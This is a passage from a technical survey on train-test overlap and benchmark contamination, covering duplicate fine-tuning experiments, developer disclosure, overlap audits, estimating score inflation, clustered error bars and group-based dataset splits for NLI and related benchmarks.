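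Spiesberger and colleagues' fine-tuning experiment on MuSR's story problems, for which they used Olmo 3, also covered MBPP and ZebraLogic. In the table, the first figure in each pair is the accuracy on the half they had duplicated and the second is the accuracy on the other half, in percent. Single figures are for items with no duplicates in the fine-tuning data:

| Fine-tuning data | MuSR | MBPP | ZebraLogic |
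|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0 | 46.4 | 36.9 |
| Exact copies | 87.9 / 87.3 | 63.0 / 48.8 | 48.4 / 43.4 |
| Semantic duplicates | 85.8 / 86.2 | 55.1 / 53.6 | 39.2 / 36.2 |
| Similar texts that are not duplicates | 68.6 | 48.8 | 22.9 |

On MuSR and MBPP, training on semantic duplicates raised accuracy almost as much on items the model had not seen in any form as on the duplicated items. On ZebraLogic, the duplicates hardly helped, and one version with heavier alterations lowered accuracy to about 28 percent. ZebraLogic is also a poor test because Olmo 3's training data already included about half of it.

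The control with similar texts gave no clear gain on MBPP or ZebraLogic either. It is weaker for MuSR than it looks, because even the closest texts in the training data had a similarity to MuSR items of only about 0.4, on a scale where identical texts score 1. The duplicates, by contrast, had the benchmark's format as well as its content, and they came with worked answers from a stronger model. Some of the gain on unseen items could therefore come from learning how to approach questions in that format.

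A further experiment used a more realistic rate of duplicates. For MBPP, about 40 percent of the closest 0.1 percent of training texts were duplicates, or 4 in 10,000 training texts. The researchers matched that rate by including four duplicates of each of 125 MuSR items, so 500 of the 10,000 fine-tuning examples were duplicates. After ten passes through the data, three models scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than the same models fine-tuned without duplicates.

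Part of the difference for Olmo 3 arose because the model trained without duplicates fell from 57.4 to 51.0 percent in the second half of the run. The dose of duplicates is realistic only in a limited sense, because it comes from MBPP, whose tasks are unusually common, while the researchers found no natural duplicates of MuSR.

These benchmarks all test programming or reasoning, so neither the prevalence figures nor the gains apply directly to NLI. SNLI would suit a repeat of the experiment because it includes differently worded captions of the same photograph. But two such captions often mention different details, so many pairs would not meet the definition of a semantic duplicate. Even when the premises match, an item's label can carry over only if the hypotheses match too.

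### What developers disclose

Outsiders can search a model's training data only if its developer publishes it, as Olmo's does. Otherwise they depend on what the developer reports. Zhang and colleagues reviewed the main language models of 30 developers, using results published before September 2024. Of the nine developers that met their standard, four had open training data and five had published overlap figures or described how they removed test items before training.

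The standard for being counted among the nine developers was low because the researchers did not judge the quality of each developer's method. OpenAI was counted for GPT-4. It had reported no contamination in its CodeForces test, but a later check found that GPT-4 solved all ten problems from before 2021 and none of the more recent ones.

Disclosure had not improved a year later. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) assessed 13 companies and found that none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its evaluations. The models assessed included OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Meta's Llama 4 (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

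The change from nine in 30 to none in 13 overstates the decline, because the later group included none of the four developers that had qualified by making their data openly available. But OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba and Writer, which are in both groups, met the earlier standard and not the later one, either because they disclosed less about their newer models or because the later standard was stricter.

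Even if developers followed the recommendations for reporting train-test overlap, they might not publish overlap figures for NLI. Zhang and colleagues ask for these figures only on benchmarks for which developers publish scores, and developers of large language models rarely publish NLI scores. Madaan and colleagues found only one major release, GPT-3 in 2020, whose paper included an NLI benchmark.

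## Measuring overlap and the inflation it causes

Anyone who has both the training data and the test set can measure how much the two overlap. Measuring how much the overlap raises a score is harder, because that depends on how the model would have scored without the overlap.

### Auditing a dataset

An audit for overlap has four steps:

1. Normalise the text so that trivial differences do not hide a match. This usually means lowercasing it and removing punctuation and extra spaces.
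2. Count exact matches for each component separately. In an NLI dataset, these are premises, hypotheses, premise-hypothesis pairs, and pairs with their labels. In a reading benchmark, they are passages, questions, answers, and questions with their answers.
3. Search the remaining items for near matches, using shared words or embeddings.
4. Have people judge a sample of the near matches, as Lewis and colleagues did for open-domain questions.

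Too much normalisation creates false matches. For example, one measure matched "good movie" with "it's still not a good movie" because it ignores common words, apparently including "not".

Overlap in different parts of a test item causes different problems, so separate counts matter. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) searches web text and distinguishes test items whose input appears alone from those whose input appears with the label. Only the second kind gives a model the answer. Pairs that recur with a different label should also be counted separately, because a model that memorised them will tend to get the test item wrong.

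Fröbe, Akiki and colleagues (2022), in *How Train-Test Leakage Affects Zero-shot Retrieval*, carried out the last two steps on search queries. They used embeddings to search about 10 million training queries for those nearest to each of the 250 topics in Robust04, a test of document search. One person judged 100 pairs with a similarity above 0.8, and these judgments showed that about 90 percent of the pairs accepted at a cut-off of 0.91 would be real matches. Two people then checked up to five of the closest queries per topic and confirmed a match for 172 topics, or 69 percent.

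The cut-off reduces false matches but can miss real ones. Nobody judged pairs below 0.8, so some of the other 78 topics may also have matches. An audit should therefore sample pairs below its cut-off too. The count also depends on what people accept as a match. Nearly half of the queries that Fröbe and colleagues confirmed as matches, across Robust04 and two related test sets, were broader or narrower than the topic rather than equivalent to it.

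### Scores by similarity

Elangovan and colleagues summarise a dataset's train-test overlap in one number. They represent each item by its word counts, find the highest cosine similarity between each test item and any training item, and average these values over the test set. When they split the protein sentences of AIMed at random, the average was 97 out of 100. It was still 67 when they kept each document's sentences together, so the shared subject accounts for much of the similarity. Counting three-word sequences instead of single words separated the two splits better, with averages of 73 and 21.

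They also tested whether BERT scores higher on items that are more similar to the training data. The table shows its scores, in percent, on four equal-sized groups of test items:

| Task | Measure | Least similar | Second group | Third group | Most similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marking chemical names (ChEMU) | F1 | 91.3 | 93.8 | 95.6 | 97.3 |
| Marking gene names (BC2GM) | F1 | 75.4 | 79.8 | 82.1 | 85.9 |
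| Finding articles on protein interactions (BC3ACT) | F1 | 57.6 | 55.9 | 60.2 | 59.8 |
| The same task | Accuracy | 88.8 | 82.7 | 79.5 | 77.3 |
| Judging film reviews (SST-2) | Accuracy | 92.8 | 93.2 | 94.1 | 92.9 |

Scores rise steadily on the two tasks that involve marking names, but there is no clear trend on SST-2. Elangovan and colleagues also divided the items into fixed bands of similarity, where SST-2 accuracy rises from 85.0 percent at similarities below 25 to 96.8 percent at 75 and above. But the lowest band holds only 1.1 percent of the sentences. Its scores are consistent with three errors in 20 sentences, which is too few sentences to establish a trend.

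On BC3ACT, accuracy falls by more than 11 points as test items become more similar to the training data, while F1 rises slightly. Elangovan and colleagues suggest that the mix of labels may be responsible. Half of the training items are positive, compared with about 15 percent of the test items, and the positive test items are more similar to the training data on average. When test items are grouped by similarity, the groups therefore contain different shares of positive items, which can change both measures even if the model has memorized nothing.

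### Copying the nearest label

A similarity score does not show whether the resemblance helps to predict the label. To test this, Kambhatla, Nguyen and Choi (2023), in *Quantifying Train-Evaluation Overlap with Nearest Neighbors*, gave each evaluation item the label of its nearest training item. They used general embeddings, which mostly reflect wording and topic, and embeddings from a version of RoBERTa that they had fine-tuned on the task. These are the accuracies in percent:

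| Method | MultiNLI | ANLI |
|---|---|---|
| Random labels | 33.2 | 33.9 |
| Nearest item, general embeddings | 45.9 | 35.3 |
| Farthest item, general embeddings | 26.7 | 33.6 |
| Nearest item, fine-tuned embeddings | 89.1 | 56.3 |
| Farthest item, fine-tuned embeddings | 2.7 | 11.1 |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa itself | 89.9 | 57.4 |

With general embeddings, copying the label of the nearest training item beats chance by about 13 points on MultiNLI but hardly at all on ANLI. ANLI items nonetheless share more words with their nearest training items, with an average overlap of 0.951, compared with 0.343 on MultiNLI. In one ANLI example, the two items have the same passage about a chocolate bar but different hypotheses. The passages evidently recur, but the label of one hypothesis barely helps predict the label of another. A model might still benefit from a familiar passage in subtler ways.

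The 89.1 percent on MultiNLI is not evidence of overlap. Fine-tuning rearranges the embeddings so that a simple final layer can separate the three labels, which brings items with the same label together whatever their subject. The model therefore usually gives a test item and its nearest training item the same label, so copying the training item's label mostly reproduces the model's own prediction. A model that handles new items well would get a similar result with no overlap.

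The other figures support this explanation. Copying the nearest item's label scores within a point of RoBERTa, and the farthest item has the right label less than 3 percent of the time. Fine-tuning also reduces the word overlap between nearest items on MultiNLI from 0.343 to 0.119. For example, the nearest neighbour of an item about courtship dances becomes one about hotels.

MultiNLI's second evaluation set is a further check because its genres do not occur in the training data. General embeddings score 32.6 percent on it, which is no better than chance, but fine-tuned ones still score 88.9 percent. If the fine-tuned score measured overlap, it should have fallen too.

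Kambhatla and colleagues also define a measure called InsSim, short for instance similarity. It is the average similarity between an evaluation item x and its k nearest training items:

InsSim(x) = [sim(x, x₁) + … + sim(x, xₖ)] / k

With k set to 5, InsSim is the average cosine similarity between an item and its five nearest neighbours in the training set. An item whose five neighbours all have a similarity of 0.6 has an InsSim of 0.6, and so does an item with one exact copy in the training set and four neighbours at 0.5. The average can hide a duplicate, so an audit should also report the highest similarity.

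InsSim also grows with the training set, because more items give more chances for a close match. With general embeddings, MultiNLI's average InsSim is 0.384 against 1,000 training items and 0.622 against all of them. Differences between datasets may therefore reflect their size.

A close training neighbour can raise or lower a model's accuracy on an item, depending on whether their labels match. Kambhatla and colleagues compared RoBERTa's accuracy on the 30 percent of items with the highest InsSim and the 30 percent with the lowest. On ANLI items whose nearest neighbour had the same label, RoBERTa scored 67.2 percent on the most similar items and 63.5 percent on the least similar. When the neighbour had a different label, it scored 49.2 percent on the most similar and 60.3 percent on the least similar.

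The researchers take this as a sign that the model relies too much on the nearest training item. They also read 100 items, drawn from five datasets, whose neighbours had a different label. In most cases, the label of the item or its neighbour was ambiguous or wrong, so some of these items would be hard whatever the model had trained on.

### Why the gap is not the inflation

Researchers commonly estimate inflation by subtracting a model's score on clean items from its score on all items. Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs*, call this the estimated performance gain and note that such comparisons show only a correlation. The gain also reflects any difference in difficulty between overlapping and clean items.

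To leave difficulty out, one has to compare scores on the same items. If p is the share of test items that overlap, then

inflation = p × (observed accuracy on overlapping items − accuracy on them without the overlapping training data)

Suppose p is 0.3, and a model scores 90 percent on the overlapping items and 75 percent on the clean ones. Its total is 79.5 percent, 4.5 points above its clean score. Now suppose that it would have scored 80 percent on the overlapping items without the overlapping training data, because they are somewhat easier. The inflation is then

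0.3 × (90 − 80) = 3 points

The other 1.5 points come from the difference in difficulty. If the overlapping items were harder than the rest, so that the model would have scored only 70 percent on them, the inflation would be 6 points, more than the gap suggests.

The 80 percent is a counterfactual, a result that would have occurred under other conditions. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, also use a counterfactual to define memorisation, as a model's performance on an example it trained on minus what its performance would have been without training on that example. Nobody can observe both for the same model, so researchers have to estimate the second.

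The formula also assumes that the overlapping training data does not affect scores on clean items. When it does, as in Spiesberger and colleagues' experiment on MuSR, one has to compare the total scores of models trained with and without the overlapping data.

Singh and colleagues may also overestimate inflation because, for each model and benchmark, they choose the similarity threshold for overlap that makes the gain most statistically significant. Picking the strongest of many noisy results tends to exaggerate the gain. For the largest Llama 1 model, they estimate gains of 18 points on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and 25 on Big Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), which largely follows their method, flags 52 percent of Natural Questions as overlapping and reports virtually no effect on the score.

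### Retraining without the overlap

The most direct way to estimate what a model would score without overlap is to remove the matching training items and retrain the model. A smaller training set can itself lower the score, so a control run should remove the same number of random items. The estimated inflation is the control run's score minus the score of the model trained without the matches.

Zheng and Jiang (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Memorization in NLP*, show how much a random-removal control can matter. They removed the training items that a model had memorised most, whether or not these matched test items. Removing 30 percent of SST-2's training items this way lowered accuracy by 1.44 points, while removing a random 30 percent lowered it by 0.70, so about half of the drop came from having less data. They trained each version five times because results vary between runs.

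Even the extra drop may reflect a loss of useful knowledge rather than inflation. Zheng and Jiang found a similar pattern on a sample of SNLI, where the most memorised items included rare word pairs such as "keyboard" and "piano". Learning such a pair also helps with new sentences. Testing both models on a separate set with no overlap would help distinguish the two explanations, because a loss of useful knowledge should lower the score on that set too.

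Researchers can also add overlapping items while keeping the size of the training set fixed. Fröbe and colleagues trained each of five search systems both with 500 queries that matched Robust04 topics and with unrelated queries in their place. On a 0-to-1 score for the first ten results, overlap raised one system from 0.194 to 0.214, significantly lowered two others, and made no significant difference to the remaining two. The share of topics with overlap, 69 percent, was therefore a poor predictor of its effect on scores.

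### Assigning the overlap at random

Researchers who control a model's training can randomly choose which test items it sees, as Magar and Schwartz did with SNLI. Bordt, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?*, did this with seven benchmarks, including the reading benchmark BoolQ. They kept 10,000 questions out of the pretraining text and inserted others between 4 and 144 times. A model with 1.6 billion parameters scored 52.1 percent on the questions it had not seen, 67.6 percent on those it saw 4 times and 95.4 percent on those it saw 144 times. The score on unseen questions estimates what the model would have scored on the inserted questions without training on them.

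This comparison works only if the inserted questions do not help with the held-out ones. Bordt and colleagues filtered all the benchmarks after finding that each contained near-duplicates or questions whose text gave the answer to another question. They also found that the effect depends on how much other text a model trains on. In their smallest model, 12 repetitions of the inserted questions raised accuracy by 18 points at about 40 training tokens per parameter but had no detectable effect at about 300.

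Groups of questions can still differ in difficulty. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) describes a similar experiment in which the effect was significant for the least and most repeated questions but not for those in between. The researchers suspect that the groups differed in ways unrelated to contamination.

*LeakScale* (Singh, 2026) avoids this problem by comparing scores on each task from a model that trained on its answer and one that did not. One copy of a model trains on the answers to half of the tasks, and another copy trains on the answers to the other half. Both copies are tested on every task, so differences in task difficulty cancel out. Training on the answers raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points. The tasks were artificial, since nothing in them indicated which of four values was right, so the size of the effect is weak evidence about NLI.

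The same design could measure inflation in an NLI dataset. Researchers would split the overlapping training items into two halves, keeping each test item's matches together, and train one model on each half plus all the non-overlapping training data. Every overlapping test item would then have a score from a model that trained on its matches and a score from one that didn't.

### Correcting for difficulty

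If retraining is impossible, a reference model that has not trained on the overlapping data can show how hard the items are. One can compare overlapping and clean items that the reference model finds equally hard, or subtract its gap between the two groups. In the earlier example, suppose the reference model scores 65 percent on the overlapping items and 60 percent on the clean ones. The estimated inflation is then

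0.3 × [(90 − 75) − (65 − 60)] = 3 points

This works only if the overlapping items are easier by the same amount for both models, which is doubtful if one model is much stronger. Lesci and colleagues use a related method that compares a model with its own earlier versions. They measure how much its performance on a batch of examples changes after it trains on them, then subtract the change on examples it never trained on.

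Xiao and Cheng (2026), in *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, apply a similar correction to the gap between scores on original and paraphrased questions. On HellaSwag, which tests choosing the right ending for a short text, even clean models scored about 21 points higher on the originals because the paraphrases were harder. After they subtracted a clean model's gap, the average remaining gap was about 19 points for models trained on test questions and −1 point for models trained only on the proper training sets.

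Comparing scores on original and paraphrased test questions fails for models that trained on paraphrases, because memorisation then raises the score on the paraphrases. A third set of newly written questions identified those models. Ranking 47 public models, most from 2023 and 2024, by paraphrases instead of originals moved no model by more than three places. If overlap inflates all scores about equally, the ranking can be right even though the scores are too high.

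A pretrained model used as the no-overlap baseline may already have seen some of the test data. *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?* (2026) trained a small language model further on text that included SQuAD items. The paper claims to measure only the effect of this added exposure, because the original model may already have seen SQuAD.

### Items that share a premise

Any estimate of inflation needs a margin of error, and the usual formula assumes that the test items are independent. Items with the same premise are not, because a model that misunderstands the premise may get all of them wrong. If every premise has m items and their results have a correlation of ρ, the variance of the average score grows by a factor of

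1 + (m − 1)ρ

With three items per premise and a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 2 × 0.2 = 1.4. The standard error is the square root of the variance, so it grows by about 18 percent. For a model that scores 80 percent on a test set of 3,000 items, the standard error is 0.86 points instead of 0.73. The 3,000 items provide as much information as about 2,140 independent ones.

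Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends clustered standard errors, which use the results to estimate the correlation between scores on questions about the same passage and also work for groups of unequal size. For Anthropic models on DROP, which has 9,622 questions on 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the usual standard error. On the high-school part of RACE, with 3,498 questions on 1,045 passages, it was 1.10 times the usual one. If the groups were equal in size, these ratios would imply correlations of about 0.54 and 0.09, so the number of questions per passage explains only part of the difference.

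The right way to group test items is by the largest source they share. SNLI-VE has about 18 test items per photograph, so even a correlation of 0.2 between items from the same photograph would roughly double the standard error.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against the usual standard-error formulas for tests with fewer than a few hundred items, and clean subsets are often smaller than that. Many researchers still report no margin of error, according to *evalci* (2026), which introduces software for calculating clustered standard errors.

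Two models that answer the same items should be compared item by item. Suppose a test set has 1,000 items, and removing the overlapping training data lowers the score from 79.5 to 76.5 percent. If the two scores were independent, the standard error of the difference would be 1.85 points, and the 3-point drop would be only 1.6 standard errors. But both models probably get many of the same items wrong. If their item-by-item results have a correlation of 0.5, the standard error falls to 1.31 points and the drop is 2.3 standard errors, which would normally count as significant.

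If each premise has three items and their differences have a correlation of 0.2, the standard error rises again, to 1.55 points. The drop is then 1.9 standard errors, just short of the usual threshold. This calculation leaves out variation between training runs, so a reliable estimate needs several runs of each model.

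## How datasets are partitioned to limit overlap

Estimating how much overlap has inflated a test score requires retraining or a trustworthy reference model. Dataset makers can avoid much of that work by carefully choosing which items go in the training set and which go in the test set. The right split depends on what they want the score to measure.

### From the claim to the split

Each claim about a model implies something to keep out of its training data:

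| Claim | What to keep out of training |
|---|---|
| The model can judge new hypotheses about texts it knows | The test hypotheses and their paraphrases |
| It can judge new texts | The test premises or passages, and anything else from the same document or photograph |
| It can relate words it has not learned about | Every word of the test pairs |
| It can handle new kinds of text | Every item from the test genres |
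| It can do a task without training for it | Every dataset for that task, and for tasks that closely resemble it |

A test set should hold out whatever will be new when the model is used; otherwise, the score measures performance on a different task. ContractNLI is split by contract, which suits a firm that asks the same questions about every new agreement. A company whose staff ask new questions about one fixed handbook should let the model train on the handbook and hold out questions instead.

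The claim being tested also determines how large a source to hold out. Bowman and colleagues split SNLI by caption, which is enough to test a claim about new captions, but SNLI-VE needed a split by photograph.

### The group split, step by step

A group split keeps all items that share a chosen attribute, or key, in the same part of the dataset. With one key, this only requires sorting the items into groups. *SMCLM* (2025), for example, groups paraphrased questions from Quora and assigns each group to training, validation or test. The same procedure would have removed most question overlap from Natural Questions if someone had identified the paraphrases.

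With two or more keys, groups can join up into chains, so the procedure has more steps:

1. Choose the keys, such as the premise and the hypothesis, and normalise the text.
2. Link any two items that have the same value for at least one key. Near-duplicates can count as the same.
3. Find the connected components. Two items belong to the same component if a path of links leads from one to the other.
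4. Assign each component whole to one part, so that the sizes and label counts come close to their targets.
5. Check that no key value occurs in more than one part.

Here are ten invented items:

| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A man is cycling over a bridge. | Someone is on a bridge. | Entailment |
| 2 | A man is cycling over a bridge. | The man is going to work. | Neutral |
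| 3 | A man is cycling over a bridge. | The bridge is empty. | Contradiction |
| 4 | Two men are playing chess in a park. | People are playing a game. | Entailment |
| 5 | Two men are playing chess in a park. | Nobody is in the park. | Contradiction |
| 6 | A man is slicing onions. | Someone is preparing food. | Entailment |
| 7 | A man is slicing onions. | The man is washing a car. | Contradiction |
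| 8 | A woman is grilling fish on a beach. | Someone is preparing food. | Entailment |
| 9 | A woman is grilling fish on a beach. | The woman is on holiday. | Neutral |
| 10 | A man is running for a bus. | The man is lying in bed. | Contradiction |

Grouping by premise alone gives five groups. Items 6 and 8 share a hypothesis, which joins the onion group to the fish group and leaves four components: {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5}, {6, 7, 8, 9} and {10}. Items 7 and 9 have nothing in common, but they must stay together because the chain 7–6–8–9 connects them.

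Suppose the target is seven training items and three test items. The test set could be either {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5} combined with {10}. The first option is better because it has one item with each label, while the second has no neutral item.

A program can find the components by starting with every item in its own group and merging two groups whenever a link joins them. Researchers can also use these components to audit an existing split. *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026) counts a test image as leaked if its group of near-duplicates also contains a training image.

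Meeting the size targets is harder when components differ in size, because a tenth of the components may contain far more or far less than a tenth of the items. *Splytters* (Larson and Shah, 2026) describes a library of 31 splitting methods, including one that searches for clusters whose sizes add up to the target for each label.

In *Refnd*, Lavertu, Côté and colleagues (2026) formally justify splitting by components. If the components capture all the relations in the data, nothing in the test set is related to anything in training. In practice, some links are missing. According to *Building a Dataset for Music Sample Identification* (2026), missing metadata can make related recordings look unconnected, so they can end up on both sides of the split. In text, a link is missing whenever a search overlooks a paraphrase.

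### When one component takes in almost everything

If the writers of items 3, 5, 7 and 10 had all written "A man is sleeping", the labels would still be contradiction, but the shared hypothesis would connect all five premises. The ten items would then form a single component, so the algorithm would have to put them all in the same part.

In large datasets, a giant component of linked groups can form quite suddenly. If links between groups fall at random, it forms once the average group is linked to more than one other group. At an average of two links, it contains about 80 percent of the groups.

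Zheng and Xu (2026), in *A Symmetric Layer-Union Audit of Component Collapse in Hierarchical Procedural Corpora*, measured the effect in six collections of instructions and similar documents. They linked passages or steps with nearly the same wording, then those from the same document, and then used both kinds of link together. The table shows the share of each collection in its largest component, in percent:

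| Collection | Same wording | Same document | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc2Dial (government services) | 1.3 | 1.6 | 98.8 |
| MyFixit (repair guides) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 41.6 |
| Human Know-How (how-to articles) | 0.8 | 0.3 | 13.8 |
| OpenPI (how-to articles) | 1.9 | 0.1 | 10.6 |
| X-WLP (laboratory protocols) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 10.4 |
| WIQA (descriptions of processes) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 1.5 |

Doc2Dial could be split normally using either key alone. Using both creates a giant component, and placing it in training would leave only 378 of the 31,602 passages for testing. WIQA does not have this problem because it has only 63 links between similarly worded steps. The two failures among the six collections cannot be used to estimate how common the problem is, because Zheng and Xu already knew about it in MyFixit when they chose the collections.

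There are three main remedies, and each has a cost that the ten items make visible.

If the premise is the only key used to split the data, items 1, 2 and 3 can still form the test set. But the hypothesis "A man is sleeping" then occurs three times in training, always labeled as a contradiction, so a model could label item 3 correctly without reading the premise.

Deleting items 5, 7 and 10 from the training set removes the shared hypothesis, but it also removes every contradiction from that set. Deleting item 3 from the test set instead removes only one item, but leaves no contradictions to test. Real datasets will often have the same problem, because a repeated hypothesis tends to have the same label each time.

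Dropping items has an advantage over keeping components whole. Item 4 can stay in training because it shares nothing with the test items, even though item 5 connected it to them. Lavertu and colleagues automate this approach for biochemical data. They cut large components into densely linked communities, assign the communities to training or test, and delete any training item that still has a link to a test item. *SituatedGen* (2023) describes a similar procedure for sentence pairs, in which the researchers deleted pairs that crossed between communities. Small test sets help when links are dense, as in the word-pair data of Gupta and colleagues.

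The makers could keep the split by premise, mark item 3 as overlapping, and report a separate score for the clean items, 1 and 2. This loses no data and also works for existing benchmarks. However, the clean items may differ from the rest, as they do here, where neither is a contradiction.

For most NLI datasets, it is probably best to group items by the largest source they share, and to deal with repeated hypotheses by reporting results separately on test items whose hypotheses don't appear in training. Items from different sources usually fall into separate groups, but a common hypothesis can link otherwise unrelated premises.

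### What each split leaves in

No split removes every kind of overlap:

| Split | Keeps apart | Cost | What it leaves in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Only the individual items | None | Shared premises, sources, hypotheses, words and writers |
| By premise | Items with the same premise | Very little | Other text from the same source, repeated hypotheses, writers' habits |
| By source document or photograph | Everything from one source | Fewer independent sources in the test set, and uneven sizes | Repeated hypotheses, writers' habits, facts that several sources mention |
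| By word | All words of the test pairs | About half of the pairs if the two vocabularies are equal in size | Similar words, and anything learned in pretraining |
| By writer | Everything one person wrote | A record of who wrote what, and uneven sizes | Premises that several writers used, and habits that come from shared instructions |
| By genre | Every item from the test genres | No training data from those genres | Common hypotheses, shared instructions and often the same writers |
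| By task family | Every dataset for a task | All training data for the task | Source texts that other tasks reuse, and anything learned in pretraining |

Drawing a new random split does not reduce overlap if duplicates are spread throughout a dataset. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026), an audit of a collection of scanned documents, found that 35.19 percent of the test set and 35.38 percent of the validation set had duplicates or near-duplicates in the training set. These nearly identical rates suggest that the overlap comes from duplicates throughout the collection rather than from an unlucky split.

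Taking fewer texts from each document does not remove the need to keep texts from the same document in the same split. Mahendra and colleagues took at most five pieces of text from any one document for IndoNLI, mainly to get a variety of topics. Under a random split, a test piece from a document that supplied five would almost always have at least one of the other four in training.

### Holding out genres and whole datasets

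Williams and colleagues split MultiNLI by genre. The training set covers five of the ten genres: fiction, government documents, the magazine *Slate*, telephone calls and travel guides. The "matched" test set uses the same five, and the "mismatched" one uses the other five, including letters and a report on the September 11 attacks.

The matched and mismatched scores were nearly equal. ESIM scored 72.3 percent on the matched test set and 72.1 percent on the mismatched one. RoBERTa, which Nie and colleagues tested on the development sets, scored 90.8 and 90.6 percent. These results are from 2017 and 2019, and newer ones are rare.

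Genres vary in difficulty, so the averages could hide a loss if the held-out genres happened to be easier. ESIM scored lowest, at 67.9 percent, on *Slate*, which was in its training data, and scored 74.7 percent on letters, a held-out genre. Still, both models have the same small gap between training and held-out genres, so sharing a genre probably adds little to a MultiNLI score.

This does not mean that MultiNLI training prepares a model for any NLI dataset. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, held out entire datasets. They included SICK, whose makers built sentence pairs automatically from captions and video descriptions. These are BERT's accuracies in percent:

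| Training data | SNLI | MultiNLI | SICK |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 90.4 | 75.5 | 56.9 |
| MultiNLI | 80.4 | 84.0 | 55.0 |

Training on the other dataset instead of the matching one lowers the score by 10.0 points on SNLI and 8.5 on MultiNLI. These figures compare down the columns, where the test items stay the same. Talman and Chatzikyriakidis compare along the rows, where a model trained on MultiNLI scores only 3.6 points lower on SNLI than on MultiNLI. Comparing down the columns is better because SNLI is an easier test.

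Those losses are much larger than the loss from changing genre within MultiNLI, even though the two datasets use similar instructions. Some of the difference may come from annotation artifacts that only one dataset has, and some from useful knowledge about captions or longer prose. The researchers also noticed that SICK defines contradiction more narrowly, closer to strict logic, so a model can lose points there for a reason unrelated to overlap.

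### Holding out the whole task

Two projects in 2021 tested whether a language model could do NLI after training on many other tasks but not on NLI. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned a model called FLAN on instructions for 62 datasets, grouped into 12 clusters such as translation, sentiment and NLI. They counted a dataset as unseen only if the model had trained on nothing from its cluster. To test NLI, they removed all the NLI and paraphrase datasets from training. They excluded paraphrase because deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing is similar to deciding whether one follows from the other.

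This policy takes a lot of compute, because each cluster needs its own fine-tuned model. Webson, Raffel and colleagues (2021), in *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization*, instead trained one main model, T0, and held out four tasks at once: working out what a pronoun refers to, choosing the sense of a word, completing sentences, and NLI. They held out NLI partly because most people find it intuitive without training, and sentence completion because it might be too similar to NLI.

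FLAN and T0 use different boundaries between tasks, and Webson and colleagues admit that dividing language problems into tasks is "fuzzy". A stricter researcher could argue that reading comprehension is also too close to NLI, because it requires judging whether a passage supports an answer.

Datasets for different tasks can also share source texts. Nie and colleagues took the premises for the first two rounds of ANLI from Wikipedia passages in HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset. T0's collection of tasks includes HotpotQA but omits the passages because they were too long. If the passages had been included, T0 could have trained on some of ANLI's premises even with every NLI dataset held out.

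Pretraining leaves the larger gap in the separation between training and test data. Webson and colleagues searched T0's pretraining text for the held-out tasks, but also note that ordinary web pages contain lists of trivia questions with answers, which amount to training data for closed-book question answering. Holding out a task during fine-tuning therefore supports the claim that nobody deliberately trained the model on it, but not the stronger claim that the model had never been exposed to it.

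### Standard, random or deliberately hard splits

Researchers also disagree about whether a benchmark should have one fixed split. In *We need to talk about standard splits*, Gorman and Bedrick (2019) worried that if researchers mainly publish record scores on one test set, they will reward systems that happen to suit it. They tested six programs that label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using newspaper text with a long-established split.

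On the standard split, the taggers scored between 96.5 and 97.7 percent, and the difference between every pair was statistically significant. Gorman and Bedrick then drew 20 random splits. Most of the ranking stayed the same, but the Stanford tagger was significantly better than the next-best tagger, LAPOS, in only one of the 20. On a relabelled version of the text, it was never significantly better than LAPOS and did worse in 14 splits. They recommended adding random splits to evaluations.

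Scores were also slightly higher on the random splits, probably because the researchers shuffled individual sentences, which put parts of the same document in both the training and test sets. In the standard split, the word "asbestos" occurs 15 times in one training document and once in the test set. Shuffling spreads such words across both sets. Random splits thus made the results less dependent on one test set but reintroduced document overlap between training and test data.

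Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, replied that random splits make systems look too good. On seven tasks, none of them NLI, they compared random splits with two deliberately hard kinds and with new text from similar sources. One hard split tested on the longest sentences. The other, an adversarial split, tested on a cluster of similar items chosen to differ from the training data. The table shows six of the tasks. A score of 0.8 means that the system avoided 80 percent of a simple baseline's errors, except for headlines, where the scores measure improvement over copying the input:

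| Task | Random | Longest sentences | Adversarial | New text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.962 | 0.960 | 0.944 | 0.927 |
| Identifying a word in a sentence | 0.527 | 0.232 | 0.250 | 0.279 |
| Detecting swapped words | 0.808 | 0.695 | 0.706 | 0.450 |
| Writing headlines | 0.095 | 0.062 | 0.040 | 0.069 |
| Predicting emojis | 0.125 | 0.196 | −0.040 | 0.091 |
| Classifying news | 0.681 | 0.720 | 0.634 | 0.618 |

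Random splits overestimated performance on new text for all seven tasks, including translation quality estimation. Even the adversarial splits did so for four of them. Random splits can also favour the wrong system. Removing one layer from the part-of-speech tagger lowered its score from 0.962 to 0.952 on random splits but raised it from 0.927 to 0.930 on new text.

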